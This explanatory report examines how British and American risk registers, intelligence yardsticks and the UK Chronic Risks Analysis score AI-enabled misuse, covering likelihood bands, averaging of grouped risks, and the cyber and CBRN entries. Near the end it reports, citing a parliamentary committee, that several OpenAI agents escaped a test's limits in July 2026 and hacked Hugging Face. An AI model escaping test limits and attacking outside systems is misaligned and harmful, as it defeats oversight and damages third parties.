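# How national risk registers and security assessments score AI-enabled misuse

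## How governments assess national risks, and the ways AI can enter

A national risk assessment is a government's formal judgement of how likely the worst things that could happen to its country are, and how much harm each would do. Officials use it to decide what to stockpile, whom to train and which emergencies to rehearse. Britain has a classified assessment, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), and since 2008 has had a public version, the National Risk Register, which covers floods and pandemics as well as terrorism and sabotage. Canada uses a similar approach under Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology*, in which experts write hypothetical scenarios and estimate the likelihood and impact of each. American intelligence agencies publish a narrower, yearly assessment of threats.

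Since 2023, governments have had to address artificial intelligence in these documents. Much of the worry is about AI-enabled misuse, meaning deliberate harm by people who use AI to plan, build or carry out an attack. Such misuse is hard to place in the assessments because they are mostly lists of events, such as a cyber attack on a power grid or a release of nerve agent. AI is a tool rather than an event, and it may make many of the listed events more likely or worse. Officials have to decide where in the list, if anywhere, to record this effect.

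### Risk, threat and the reasonable worst case

Definitions of risk usually combine likelihood and consequences. FEMA, the US emergency management agency, describes risk in its *Definitions*, taken from a 2010 Department of Homeland Security lexicon, as the potential for an unwanted outcome, determined by both factors. For natural hazards, engineers can often model the likelihood of failure. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) gives the example of the New Orleans levees, whose vulnerability is the chance that they fail under the load a storm puts on them.

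Unlike a storm, an attacker chooses the target and can wait for a better tool, so analysts assessing deliberate attacks ask whether anyone wants to carry one out (intent), whether they could (capability) and whether the target's defences would fail (vulnerability). According to the department's annotation in IADC Lexicon's *Vulnerability (degree)*, the common measure of vulnerability is the likelihood that an attempted attack succeeds. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) reports that British officials combine intent, capability and vulnerability into one percentage, but it gives no formula.

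Suppose analysts are assessing the risk that a criminal group breaks into a water company's control systems and cuts off a large city's water for weeks. Before good AI tools existed, they put the chance that a competent group would try this within two years at 20%, and the chance that an attempt would succeed at 30%. Multiplying the two gives a 6% chance of a successful attack. AI then lets groups that lacked the skill try, which raises the chance of an attempt to 30%, and it makes each attempt more effective, which raises the chance of success to 40%. The product is now 12%. Uplift is the extra ability or chance of success that AI gives an attacker over the tools already available. In this invented example, uplift accounts for the rise from 30% to 40% in the chance of success, and the additional attempts account for the rest of the doubling.

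The figures are made up, but the event is plausible. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reported that the British register of July 2026 has a new entry for destructive malware in a water company's systems. AI can also help defenders. In October 2026 the British government announced that two pilots with frontier AI had helped it find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses in its own systems (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)). Whether a given attack has become more likely therefore depends on what defenders have done as well as on how much attackers' tools have improved.

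A likelihood also has to refer to a specific event. The British method uses a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible form of a risk after officials exclude highly unlikely variants. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) warns that this scenario is not a prediction of what will most probably happen. The percentage given is the chance that this scenario, rather than a milder version, occurs at least once in a fixed period, which is two years for malicious risks and five for accidents and natural hazards. This matters for AI because the scenario fixes the severity. If AI let the criminals hit five water companies at once, the 12% for one company would not reflect the change, and officials would have to rewrite the scenario or add another.

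The British system also divides risks into acute and chronic. An acute risk is a discrete event that may need an emergency response, like the attack on the water company. A chronic risk is a continuing problem that erodes security, the economy or society over years. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as an example of a chronic risk, along with climate change and resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs. A separate UK government document, *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), covers 26 chronic risks. A chronic risk can make an acute one more likely or more serious. At each update of the register, the departments responsible for acute risks must now show how chronic risks, including AI, make those events worse.

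A threat assessment judges what adversaries intend and can do, usually without estimating the damage to expect. For the invented attack, it might read "criminal groups probably will target water companies", from which a minister would learn whom to watch. A risk assessment would give the chance that a city loses its water and the likely toll, so that the minister could compare the attack with a flood and divide a budget between them. A threat assessment is therefore the wrong place to look for a probability of AI-enabled catastrophe.

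### Phrases, bands and point estimates

Official judgements of likelihood come in three forms.

- A phrase: the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), in its *Annual Threat Assessment*, wrote that hostile cyber groups "almost certainly will continue malicious cyber activities".
- A band or score: the British guide to the 2026 register puts a future pandemic at 5–25% over five years, with a catastrophic impact.
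- A point estimate with its uncertainty: for the invented attack on the water company, this might be 12% over two years, with a 90% interval from 4% to 30%.

The third form is rare in published national assessments. American event trees, which break an attack into steps and multiply the probabilities along each path, can produce it. Intelligence agencies have also tried plain percentages. Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* describes a January 1976 experiment in which the US Defense Intelligence Agency put percentages into some of its assessments. Dissatisfaction with the quality of intelligence reaching the White House partly prompted the experiment.

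An analyst's uncertainty interval is as useful as the estimate itself. A range of 4% to 30%, for example, shows readers how thin the evidence is. The probability bands in a risk register look similar but don't measure uncertainty. Officials place each estimate in a band of fixed width, such as 5–25%, however much or little they know about the event. In the 2023 register, they showed their uncertainty separately, with lines extending from each dot on the risk chart.

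### The two probability yardsticks

The ambiguity of phrases that express probability is an old problem in intelligence analysis. *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay on the CIA's website, begins its history of the subject with an example from March 1951, when American analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Britain and the United States now each have a probability yardstick, an official table that ties each phrase to a range of percentages. The British one belongs to the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for analysts across government, and the current version is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The American one is part of Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which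 oversees the American intelligence agencies.

| British phrase (PHIA) | British range | American phrases (Directive 203) | American range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
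| Likely or probable | about 55–75% | Likely; probable | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | about 80–90% | Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% | Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

The two countries differ most on the word "unlikely". A British analyst means roughly 25% to 35%, while an American may mean anything from 20% to 45%. A 42% chance is therefore "unlikely" on the American scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The two ranges for "likely" nearly match. The British scale also has gaps between its ranges, so no phrase covers 22% or an even chance. The American ranges are continuous from 1% to 99%, but no phrase covers a chance below 1%.

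Britain's register uses these terms in a third way. In the 2023 edition, "highly unlikely" means 5–25%, a wider range than the intelligence yardstick's 10–20%. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 edition uses the same phrase and range for the water attack. "Remote chance" means anything under 5%, a range that the register's 1 to 5 likelihood score divides into three.

The bottom of the yardstick matters most for the worst kinds of misuse. Suppose AI raised the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack over two years from 0.1% to 0.8%. The chance would be eight times higher, but a British analyst following the yardstick would write "remote chance" both times. The register's score would at least move up one step. The yardstick's phrases work reasonably well for common events, but they can hide large changes in the likelihood of rare and catastrophic ones.

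Readers and writers may also not follow the tables closely. An older CIA survey, *Def of Estimative Expressions*, found that analysts and policymakers most often took "unlikely" to mean 20%, which is below today's British range and at the edge of the American one. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski ran a quiz on such phrases, described in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, and answers varied most for "realistic possibility". A contributor to The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of American assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the framework of Directive 203. That is one person's experience, but it is a reason not to read an American "likely" as exactly 55–80%.

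British analysts do not express likelihood as a single number because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. Britain and the United States both ask analysts to state separately how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. British analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low after considering their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and fast-changing the subject is. American analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, in case readers confuse them. An AI-enabled attack could easily be rated "unlikely" with low confidence, because the tools change faster than the evidence about them. A reader who saw only the likelihood would be too reassured.

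### Four ways to record AI

However they express likelihood, officials must also decide where AI goes. They can list it as a risk of its own, treat it as a factor that raises existing risks, describe it as a long-term trend, or leave it out. Even if they all agreed that the hypothetical attack on the water company had a 6% likelihood without AI and 12% with it, what the public learned would depend heavily on which option they chose.

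If AI has its own entry, the register includes a line headed "AI-enabled attack on a water company", with a likelihood that readers can follow from one edition to the next. It is hard to decide which attacks to count. Once nearly every competent hacker uses AI, nearly every attack is AI-enabled, and the likelihood in the entry will be close to 12%. That is twice what AI has added, because half of those attacks would have happened anyway. The same attacks would also fall under the ordinary entry for water, so anyone who added the two would count them twice. A separate entry makes most sense where the emergency itself would be different. In October 2026 the British government began to prepare for serious incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision, reasoning that such an incident could move faster and spread wider than those it is used to. This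 is response planning, not a register entry, but the same reasoning could lead to one.

Treating AI as a factor is tidier, because the water entry stays as it was and only its likelihood goes up. An earlier UK government paper, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, supports this approach. It judged that generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones. The guide to the 2026 register likewise says that AI can make cyber attacks faster and open to less skilled people. The approach also suits the purpose of a register, which is to plan for consequences whatever their cause. An official who has to send water tankers has little need to know how the malware was written. But if AI doubles the chance of the attack from 6% to 12%, the published band stays at 5–25%, whereas a rise from 3% to 6% would move the entry up a band.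 Whether readers notice AI's effect therefore depends on the starting estimate. The entry also doesn't state how much difference AI made, which an official would want to know when deciding whether AI companies need stricter safeguards.

If a register treats AI as a long-term trend, readers learn that AI will make cyber attacks easier over the coming years, and perhaps why, but they no longer get the city, the two-year period or the 12%. This helps with strategy but not with deciding how many tankers to keep. Governments can also point to such an entry when asked for something more definite. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which humans lose control of AI, a different danger from misuse. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied that the 2025 register already referred to the challenges of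 AI as a chronic risk.

If a register leaves AI out, its entry for the water attack appears in the 5–25% band with no mention of AI. This case is the hardest to interpret, because the entry would look the same whether officials found AI's effect small, included it in the likelihood without comment, kept their view classified, or never considered it. The American threat assessment of March 2026 is a milder example. Its technology chapter mentions that AI could influence offensive and defensive cyber operations, but its sections on cyber threats and weapons of mass destruction do not mention AI. The omission from the cyber section does not show that the agencies think AI makes no difference to hackers.

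## The UK National Security Risk Assessment and its public register

Britain's 2026 register lists 95 risks but has no separate entry for AI-enabled misuse. If AI has changed the official view of an attack, the change is included in the entry for that type of attack, such as a cyber attack on hospitals or an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or materials. Whether a reader could notice the change depends on how officials turn judgements into scores, and the government has published most of that method.

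### How a risk gets in, and who scores it

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published an internal document containing an earlier version of the test that risks must pass to enter the classified assessment. A risk had to be a civil emergency, as defined by the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, or otherwise a serious threat to national security, and there had to be a credible possibility of it happening within two years. This generally meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. For an attack, officials could instead rely on credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability to carry it out and that the country was vulnerable to it. Under that test, a new kind of AI-enabled attack could enter the assessment before anyone had estimated its probability.

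A danger that passes the test may still not get its own entry. Officials want a representative set of emergencies rather than a list of every variant, so an attack using AI-written malware could fall under an existing entry.

The UK government reported in the 2023 register that the latest full assessment drew on hundreds of experts and 25,000 pieces of data. Each risk has an owner, a department or other public body that judges how likely it is and how much harm it would do. The owners of the electricity, gas, banking and hospital entries therefore each have to judge separately how AI helps hackers. Their shared reference is the government's separate analysis of chronic risks.

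### Likelihood

The owner of each risk estimates the percentage chance of its reasonable worst-case scenario and converts it to a score from 1 to 5. For attacks, the estimate covers two years because, according to the UK government's 2026 guide, malicious threats can change much more quickly than other risks. In 2023 officials lengthened the period for accidents and natural hazards to five years, on the grounds that they could assess these with confidence further ahead.

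| Score | Chance over the whole period | Chance per year, attacks (two-year period) | Chance per year, other risks (five-year period) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 25% | over 13.4% | over 5.6% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 2.5–13.4% | 1.0–5.6% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.5–2.5% | 0.2–1.0% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.1–0.5% | 0.04–0.2% |
| 1 | under 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.04% |

Only the first two columns are official. The yearly figures assume the chance is the same every year. If p is the chance over n years, the chance in one year is 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n). For example, a 25% chance over two years, the top of the 5–25% band, is a 1 − √0.75, or 13.4%, chance in one year.

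Officials put attacks and hazards on a single scale so that planners can compare them. The scores are somewhat misleading as a guide to annual likelihood. A pandemic and a cyber attack on infrastructure both score 4, but that score corresponds to a 1.0–5.6% chance per year for the pandemic and 2.5–13.4% for the cyber attack. An attack is about two and a half times as likely per year as a hazard with the same score.

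The highest likelihood score starts at 25% because everything in the assessment is fairly unlikely. The scale is finer than the intelligence yardstick for low probabilities, where most of the worst attacks fall, but much coarser above 25%, where a 30% chance and a 95% chance get the same score.

### Impact

Owners also rate the scenario from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions:

- human welfare, which covers deaths, injuries, illness and evacuation
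- behaviour, including public outrage
- essential services such as water, power, transport and healthcare
- the economy
- the environment
- security, including the police, the armed forces and the borders
- international relations and order.

They then combine the seven ratings into one overall score. The government has published examples of what each level means for three of the measures.

| Impact score | Label | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
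|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | Limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | tens of millions |
| 3 | Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | billions |
| 5 | Catastrophic | over 1,000 | over 2,000 | tens of billions |

More than 1,000 deaths therefore count as catastrophic, but a risk can also reach the top score through another dimension. In its 2026 guide the UK government describes the overall score as driven by the most severe consequences across the seven dimensions. A failure of the water supply was in the "minor" row of the 2025 matrix, the chart that plots likelihood against impact. It rose to "catastrophic" in the 2026 edition after further analysis showed much larger effects on essential services than officials had expected. A change in the analysis alone can evidently move a score by four steps, so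 a change in score may not reflect a change in the threat.

The top score on the scale also has no upper limit, so an attack that kills 2,000 people and one that kills 200,000 both rate 5 for deaths. If AI helped a group make a biological weapon that spread further, making the worst plausible attack a hundred times deadlier, the entry would look the same unless officials also rewrote the published scenario.

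### Expert challenge, grouping and averaging

Outside experts and government specialists then review the owners' work. For the 2023 edition, officials set up review groups by theme, including one for cyber and one for CBRN risks. The experts could add information, point out uncertainties and identify long-term trends that affect a risk, and AI would naturally count as one of those trends. But officials called these "impact review groups", and the experts helped resolve inconsistencies in the impact scores. According to the published description, they had a smaller role in checking likelihood, where the effect of help from AI would often appear first.

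The last step before publication hides the most detail, because officials combine the most sensitive risks into groups and place each group on the public matrix at the average of its members' scores. This is largely why the 2026 matrix has only 73 positions for 95 risks. In 2023, position 11 alone represented nine scenarios. The Cabinet Office's *Cyber attacks on infrastructure* (2023) lists them as attacks on electricity, gas, fuel, civil nuclear sites, telecommunications, transport, health and social care, a retail bank and the wider financial infrastructure.

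Averaging the scores of a group of events can understate the chance that at least one of them will happen. Suppose a group holds three attacks with chances of 0.5%, 2% and 12% over two years. Their scores are 2, 3 and 4, which average 3, so the group appears in the 1–5% column. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 14%. News reports have tended to miss this. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government* reported in 2023 that a serious cyber attack on critical infrastructure had a 5–25% chance of happening within two years. If each of the nine scenarios had a chance of just 5% and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 37%. Real attacks aren't independent, since the same hostile state might be behind several, so the true figure could be much lower. The range on the matrix describes a typical member of the group, but most readers would want to know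 the chance that any of them will happen.

Averaging also makes a group slow to change position on the matrix. If AI raised the score of one of the nine scenarios by one step, the average would rise by 0.11. If officials round to the nearest whole number and all nine scenarios began with the same score, five would have to rise by one step before the group changed column. AI could therefore make attacks on hospitals far more likely without any change in the public matrix.

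### AI in the 2023, 2025 and 2026 editions

In the 2023 register, the UK government briefly discussed AI among its examples of chronic risks. It said AI could increase harmful misinformation and, if the country handled the technology badly, reduce economic competitiveness, but it did not list attacks among the possible effects. Officials had finished the underlying assessment in autumn 2022, at about the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the likelihoods they published in August 2023 can hardly have taken account of how chatbots might help attackers. Those likelihoods covered a two-year period that ended around autumn 2024, before the next edition came out.

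Officials had also just moved chronic risks out of the classified assessment to keep it useful to emergency planners. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, responded that this made a timely assessment of chronic risks important, and that such an assessment should include extreme risks and look 15 to 25 years ahead.

The next edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), came out in January 2025 and repeated the two examples almost word for word. AI became one line in a table of chronic risks, with no score for likelihood or impact. Officials explained that the usual estimates of probability and impact work less well for chronic risks because these risks are systemic and enduring.

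The 2025 edition was the first to follow a "dynamic" process, in which officials update individual risks when the evidence changes instead of redoing the whole assessment every few years. This should suit AI, since risk owners no longer have to wait for the next full assessment to make changes. The edition listed eleven changes since 2023. Officials had updated the scenarios for cyber attacks on health care and transport, but they changed only the scores for conventional attacks on infrastructure, disruption of oil trade routes and African swine fever. The cyber and CBRN scores did not change, but this is weak evidence about AI, because officials may have reviewed those scores and kept them or not yet reviewed them.

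The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, moved AI closer to the scored entries. In the accompanying guide, officials wrote that they monitor how current and emerging AI capabilities affect the risks in the register, giving cyber attacks as an example. Risk owners must also produce evidence of how chronic risks worsen acute ones, which gives AI a formal way to affect the scores. For instance, the owner of the entry for a cyber attack on electricity has to show how AI could make that attack worse. The guide doesn't explain how this evidence is used. An owner might raise the likelihood, write a more severe scenario, or add background without changing the score.

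### The new cyber entries

Seven risks were new in 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026). Three of them are cyber attacks, and Infosecurity Magazine summarised their scenarios:

- **Data infrastructure.** A sophisticated attacker disrupts one or more data centres that house many organisations' computers, and steals customer data, intellectual property or details of operations. Getting systems running again could take days to weeks, and restoring the information could take years.
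- **Water infrastructure.** An attacker gets into the systems that control a water company's equipment and plants destructive malware, so that the company can no longer see or control what its equipment is doing. A large population loses water and wastewater services, people die or fall ill, and recovery could take several months.
- **Policing.** An attack compromises investigations and prosecutions, puts staff at risk and cuts officers off from intelligence. The worst effects last several days and the disruption could last months.

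All three are rated as having a 5–25% likelihood over two years, or about 2.5–13% a year, and a "moderate" impact. The magazine gave the impact as up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. Those figures are the upper limits of score 3 on the general scale, so they are better read as a definition of "moderate" than as an estimate for these attacks.

These three attacks are very different, so their identical ratings are suspicious. The ratings also match that of position 11 on the matrix, the combined entry for cyber attacks on infrastructure. Officials may have judged each attack separately and reached the same answer, but more probably they added the new entries to the group, and the register shows the group's average beside each one. If so, the public can't tell whether the government thinks an attack on a water company is more likely than one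 on a police force.

The combined entry for cyber attacks on infrastructure also had the same rating in 2023 and 2025. AI tools for hacking improved a great deal between the first and last of those editions, but the unchanged rating doesn't show whether they affected the risk. Better defences may have cancelled out the attackers' gains, the likelihood may have risen within a wide band, or the average may have hidden a change in some of the scenarios.

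According to the UK government's 2026 guide, officials added the water entry to reflect what they had learned from reported cyber attacks on the water sector. They presented the new data infrastructure entries as a response to the country's reliance on vulnerable technology. The Cabinet Office announced the new entries "amid a rapid increase in the sophistication and proliferation of artificial intelligence", and Darren Jones, the minister who presented the register to Parliament, said that AI offers criminals new ways to carry out cyber attacks. AI is part of the background to these entries, but there is no sign that officials calculated its effect on any of them.

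The attack on a water company is also oddly scored compared with the older entry for a failure of the water supply. Both have a likelihood score of 4, but the failure has a catastrophic impact and the attack a moderate one. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), by BCI, a professional body for business continuity, identified the failure and a pandemic as the two most severe risks in the register. Officials presumably had a more limited outage in mind when they wrote the cyber scenario. An AI-enabled attack on several companies at once could have an impact much closer to that of the supply failure.

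Interference in democratic processes, another risk added in 2026, covers attacks on election systems, the leaking of hacked documents and the deterioration of the online information space. Misinformation, which officials have associated with AI since 2023, could now be counted under this acute entry.

### Attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

*Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, the web version of the Cabinet Office's 2023 entry, says that terrorists, hostile states and criminals all remain interested in these methods. It judges that terrorists in Britain are more likely to use knives, vehicles or improvised bombs, but it doesn't rule out a CBRN attack.

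The register sorts such attacks into three groups by scale and does not separate them by weapon. In 2023, officials gave a larger-scale attack a likelihood of 1–5% over two years and a catastrophic impact. In 2025, they renumbered the groups but kept the scores. "Risk 7" was the smaller-scale group in 2023 and the larger-scale group in 2025, so a reader comparing the two editions by risk number could wrongly conclude that the impact had risen from limited to catastrophic.

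| Group | 2023 and 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger-scale attacks | 1–5%, catastrophic | apparently under 0.2%, catastrophic |
| Medium-scale attacks | 5–25%, moderate | apparently 1–5%, significant |
| Smaller-scale attacks | 5–25%, limited | apparently 5–25%, limited |

The 2026 column is partly inferred from the matrix in the UK government's guide. The guide identifies risks 7, 8 and 9 as CBRN attacks without saying which is which, but their impact ratings fit the 2025 order of larger, smaller and medium. Risk 7 shares a cell with risks 27 and 28, which seem to be the two nuclear accident risks, one at a British site and one overseas. Both accident risks had a likelihood under 0.2% in 2025, so larger-scale attacks are probably in the lowest likelihood band.

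If it is right, the published likelihood of a larger-scale attack fell at least fivefold, from 1% or more to less than 0.2%, skipping a band. In yearly terms, it fell from 0.5–2.5% to under 0.1%. The guide contains no explanation specific to CBRN. Officials wrote only that further evidence on likelihood and impact had strengthened a number of the terrorist and state assessments, and that changes across the edition reflect the government's preventive work, new risks and better understanding.

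Nothing in this connects the fall to AI, and uplift from AI would by itself raise the likelihood. The fall may have happened because officials redrew the scenario groups. Medium-scale attacks seem to have become both rarer and more severe, as would happen if some of the less extreme scenarios had moved down from the larger-scale group. That would leave the rarest scenarios in the larger-scale group and lower its average likelihood without any change in the danger. More severe scenarios, or new intelligence about particular hostile groups, could have had a similar effect. AI may even have raised the estimate for biological attacks while something else lowered the average by more.

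Local registers list separately some risks that the national register merges. Local emergency planners work from the classified assessment. The London Fire Brigade's *Summary of Changes to High and Very High London Risk Register* (2025) has separate lines for a biological attack in an unenclosed urban area, chemical attacks in enclosed and unenclosed areas, and a nuclear attack by a non-state group. London rated all of these "very high" and marked them as static, meaning unchanged. It also listed two risks that that year's national register left out: a nuclear attack by a state on the British mainland or overseas interests, and a high-powered electromagnetic pulse.

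The separate lines matter because AI may help with some weapons much more than others. Someone trying to grow a pathogen might learn a lot from a good AI model, while someone trying to build a nuclear device would still need the material. A rating for biological attack alone could reflect that difference, which would be mostly obscured in a national group that averages biological attacks with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones of similar scale. But London's rating combines likelihood and impact in one phrase, so a biological attack could have become more likely and still be labelled "static".

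### How far AI could raise a risk without changing its score

Even when a risk has its own entry, its score tracks changes in likelihood only roughly, because the bands are wide. In the middle of the scale, each band's upper limit is five times its lower limit, so a risk at the bottom of the 5–25% band could double in likelihood twice and still score 4. A rise from 24% to 26% increases the likelihood by only a twelfth but raises the score to 5.

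If risks are spread evenly across a likelihood band on the matrix's logarithmic scale, about 57% of them could double in likelihood and keep their score, and 32% could triple. If AI doubled the likelihood of every attack in the middle three bands, somewhat fewer than half of those entries would change score, and readers might conclude that AI had made some attacks more likely and left the others alone. The exact percentages depend on the assumption of an even spread, but the potential for this misreading is fairly robust to it.

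The top and bottom bands are wider still. A risk in the top band could go from 26% to 90% and keep the same score. The entry test, a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year, gives a rough lower limit for the bottom band of about 0.002% over two years. That band runs up to 0.2%, so a risk that had only just qualified could become a hundred times more likely and still score 1. The true range could be wider, because officials may have changed the test since then and it never set a firm minimum for attacks.

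Larger-scale CBRN attacks now seem to be in that lowest band. Suppose the chance of such an attack over two years was 0.01%, and AI raised it tenfold to 0.1%. Most ministers would want to know about that rise, since the attack could kill well over 1,000 people, but the public matrix would be identical in both editions because both figures fall in the same band. Officials could still follow the increase, because the responsible department estimates a percentage before converting it to a score.

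## AI in the UK's Chronic Risks Analysis and unpublished AI risk register

The Chronic Risks Analysis, published on 8 July 2025, is the UK government's first dedicated assessment of medium- and long-term risks. The use and capability of AI is one of its 26 subjects, so an official who has to show how AI worsens an acute risk, such as a cyber attack on the electricity system, would naturally look there. Civil servants also keep a separate AI risk register, which ministers promised in 2024 to publish but have not.

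### Why AI went into a separate document

Emergency planners need to know what might happen and on what scale, such as how many people would be hurt or how long the power would be off. They can't work out either from a gradual change in what AI can do. After chronic risks were removed from the classified assessment, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science devised a different method for them that didn't use the usual estimates of probability. They reviewed the evidence on each risk and had academics and other departments challenge it. They then ran workshops to imagine possible futures and mapped which chronic and acute risks affect one another. In the introduction to the analysis, the UK government wrote that it "is not about predicting the future".

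This reasoning fits some effects of AI better than others. Job losses spread over ten years have no starting date, and a percentage chance of "AI disrupting employment" would mean little. A biological attack planned with a chatbot, by contrast, would have a date, a place and a death toll. Officials keep the attack itself in the acute register, so separating acute from chronic risks can work for misuse too, as long as the owners of acute risks can learn from the chronic document how much difference AI makes.

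### The entry on AI

The four-page AI entry concentrates on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Officials attribute the technology's rapid progress to breakthroughs in machine learning, more computing power and very large training datasets. They say the computing power used to train models doubles every three to four months, which works out at an eightfold to sixteenfold increase each year.

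The AI entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis lists a wide mix of harms, including biased decisions, corrupted training data, breaches of privacy and copyright, job losses and the resulting fall in tax revenue, wider global inequality and higher energy use. It covers misuse in only a few sentences, which say that AI can produce convincing disinformation, help hackers, let less skilled people attempt attacks, and enable fraud and the production of child sexual abuse images. Biological weapons appear only in a diagram at the end, where a line connects AI to the acute risk of a CBRN attack with the note that frontier AI may help design them. The entry does not mention loss of control.

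Officials divided possible developments into "short-term trajectories" and "longer-term uncertainties" without giving dates for either. They wrote that easier access to AI, particularly to open-source models, could empower less sophisticated attackers in the short term. Over the longer term, they were unsure how many jobs AI would displace, and thought an AI arms race might make it harder for countries to agree on how to manage misuse. They came closest to a timetable in their advice on running workshops, which suggests imagining a scenario one year ahead and then extending it to 20 years and beyond.

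That advice also contains one of the document's fullest accounts of an AI-enabled attack. In the example, AI-designed ransomware makes cyber attacks more frequent and more severe. Companies try to hire more defenders, but too few skilled people are available, so many stay vulnerable. The chain of causes is sensible, and an analyst could put a probability on each step, but officials offered it only as a prompt for discussion.

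The Chronic Risks Analysis doesn't score AI or any other risk for likelihood or impact. Readers can't tell whether the government worries more about AI or about plant pests, which get an entry of the same length and format. The analysis does count connections between risks, which is the closest it comes to a ranking. State threats have the most direct connections, with terrorism, cyber security and climate change tied for second. Officials gave no total for AI, and a total would be a poor measure of danger because a link to a biological attack counts the same as a link to a rise in scams.

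This is a problem for the owners of acute risks. In the invented example of an attack on a water company, the chance of success over two years was 6% before accounting for AI. The risk's owner would learn from the analysis that AI could make cyber attacks more sophisticated, but not whether to raise the figure to 7% or 12%. Two departments could reach very different answers from the same page.

The analysis may also age quickly. Officials called it a snapshot and planned to publish a new one before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until 2029. Its assessment of AI may therefore go four years without an update, whereas officials can revise the register, which covers risks such as flooding, at any time.

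### Misuse in the entries on terrorism, cyber threats and biology

The entries on other chronic risks contain more of the material on AI-enabled misuse. The accompanying diagrams show only examples of connections.

| Entry | How AI could help attackers | When | Acute risks in the entry's diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Easier access for less skilled attackers; more sophisticated cyber attacks; design of biological weapons | Easier access in the short term; no period for the rest | Cyber attack; CBRN attack |
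| Terrorism | Cyber attacks, disinformation and design of biological weapons | More sophisticated methods in the longer term | CBRN attack; attacks in public places; cyber attack on a bank |
| Cyber threats | Opportunistic attackers quickly become more capable | Short term | Cyber attack on a bank; malicious aviation incident; conventional attack |
| Engineering biology | Engineered biological weapons | Short term | None |

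The entries differ on timing. Officials treated a shift by terrorists towards more technical methods as a longer-term uncertainty, but in the engineering biology entry they wrote that malicious actors could, in the short term, seek to combine AI and biology to make weapons. Both could be true, since "malicious actors" includes states, and seeking to build a weapon is far from succeeding. But the owner of the CBRN entry, who assesses risk over two years, needs to know which view applies to a terrorist group.

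The terrorism entry shows that recent attacks have been low-tech. Nine attacks between 2018 and 2023 killed six people, and almost 80% of attacks since 2018 involved blades or blunt weapons. Officials wrote that AI could give terrorists capabilities they could not previously obtain, and cited two government documents from 2023. The engineering biology entry cites a 2021 Ministry of Defence paper, which predates ChatGPT, for its point about AI and engineered weapons. These claims may well be right, but they rely little on tests of the models that people were using in 2025.

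In the engineering biology entry, officials list large language models, cheaper tools and open-source resources among the things that have made the field easier to enter. They also warn that specialised AI tools for biology could help create new pathogens and toxins. Yet the entry's diagram has no line to the CBRN attack in the acute register. AI's connection to that attack appears in the AI and terrorism entries instead.

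Only the cyber entry gives both a standard likelihood term and a timeframe for an AI-related threat. It repeats a 2024 judgement by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the following two years. Officials added that AI could also strengthen defences, but that companies might adopt it unevenly, leaving some more exposed than others.

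### An earlier forecast that used probabilities

Officials had already given probabilities for AI misuse in the UK government's 2023 paper on generative AI, which used the intelligence yardstick for developments up to 2025. They judged that generative AI would almost certainly let less skilled attackers carry out attacks previously beyond them, and that it was unlikely, meaning a chance of about 25–35%, to automate hacking fully by 2025. They also judged that the need for physical supplies would almost certainly still hold back terrorists who wanted to use it for sophisticated physical attacks. The first judgement has held up well. In April 2026, two ministers told businesses in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that AI models were becoming capable of hacking work that used to require rare expertise. The judgement on full automation seems to have held for its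 period, but not for long afterwards. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, recounts how several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A single outcome can't prove a 25–35% forecast wrong, but readers can check the forecast against events and ask officials to revise it, which they can't do with a statement that AI "could" increase risk.

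### The unpublished AI risk register

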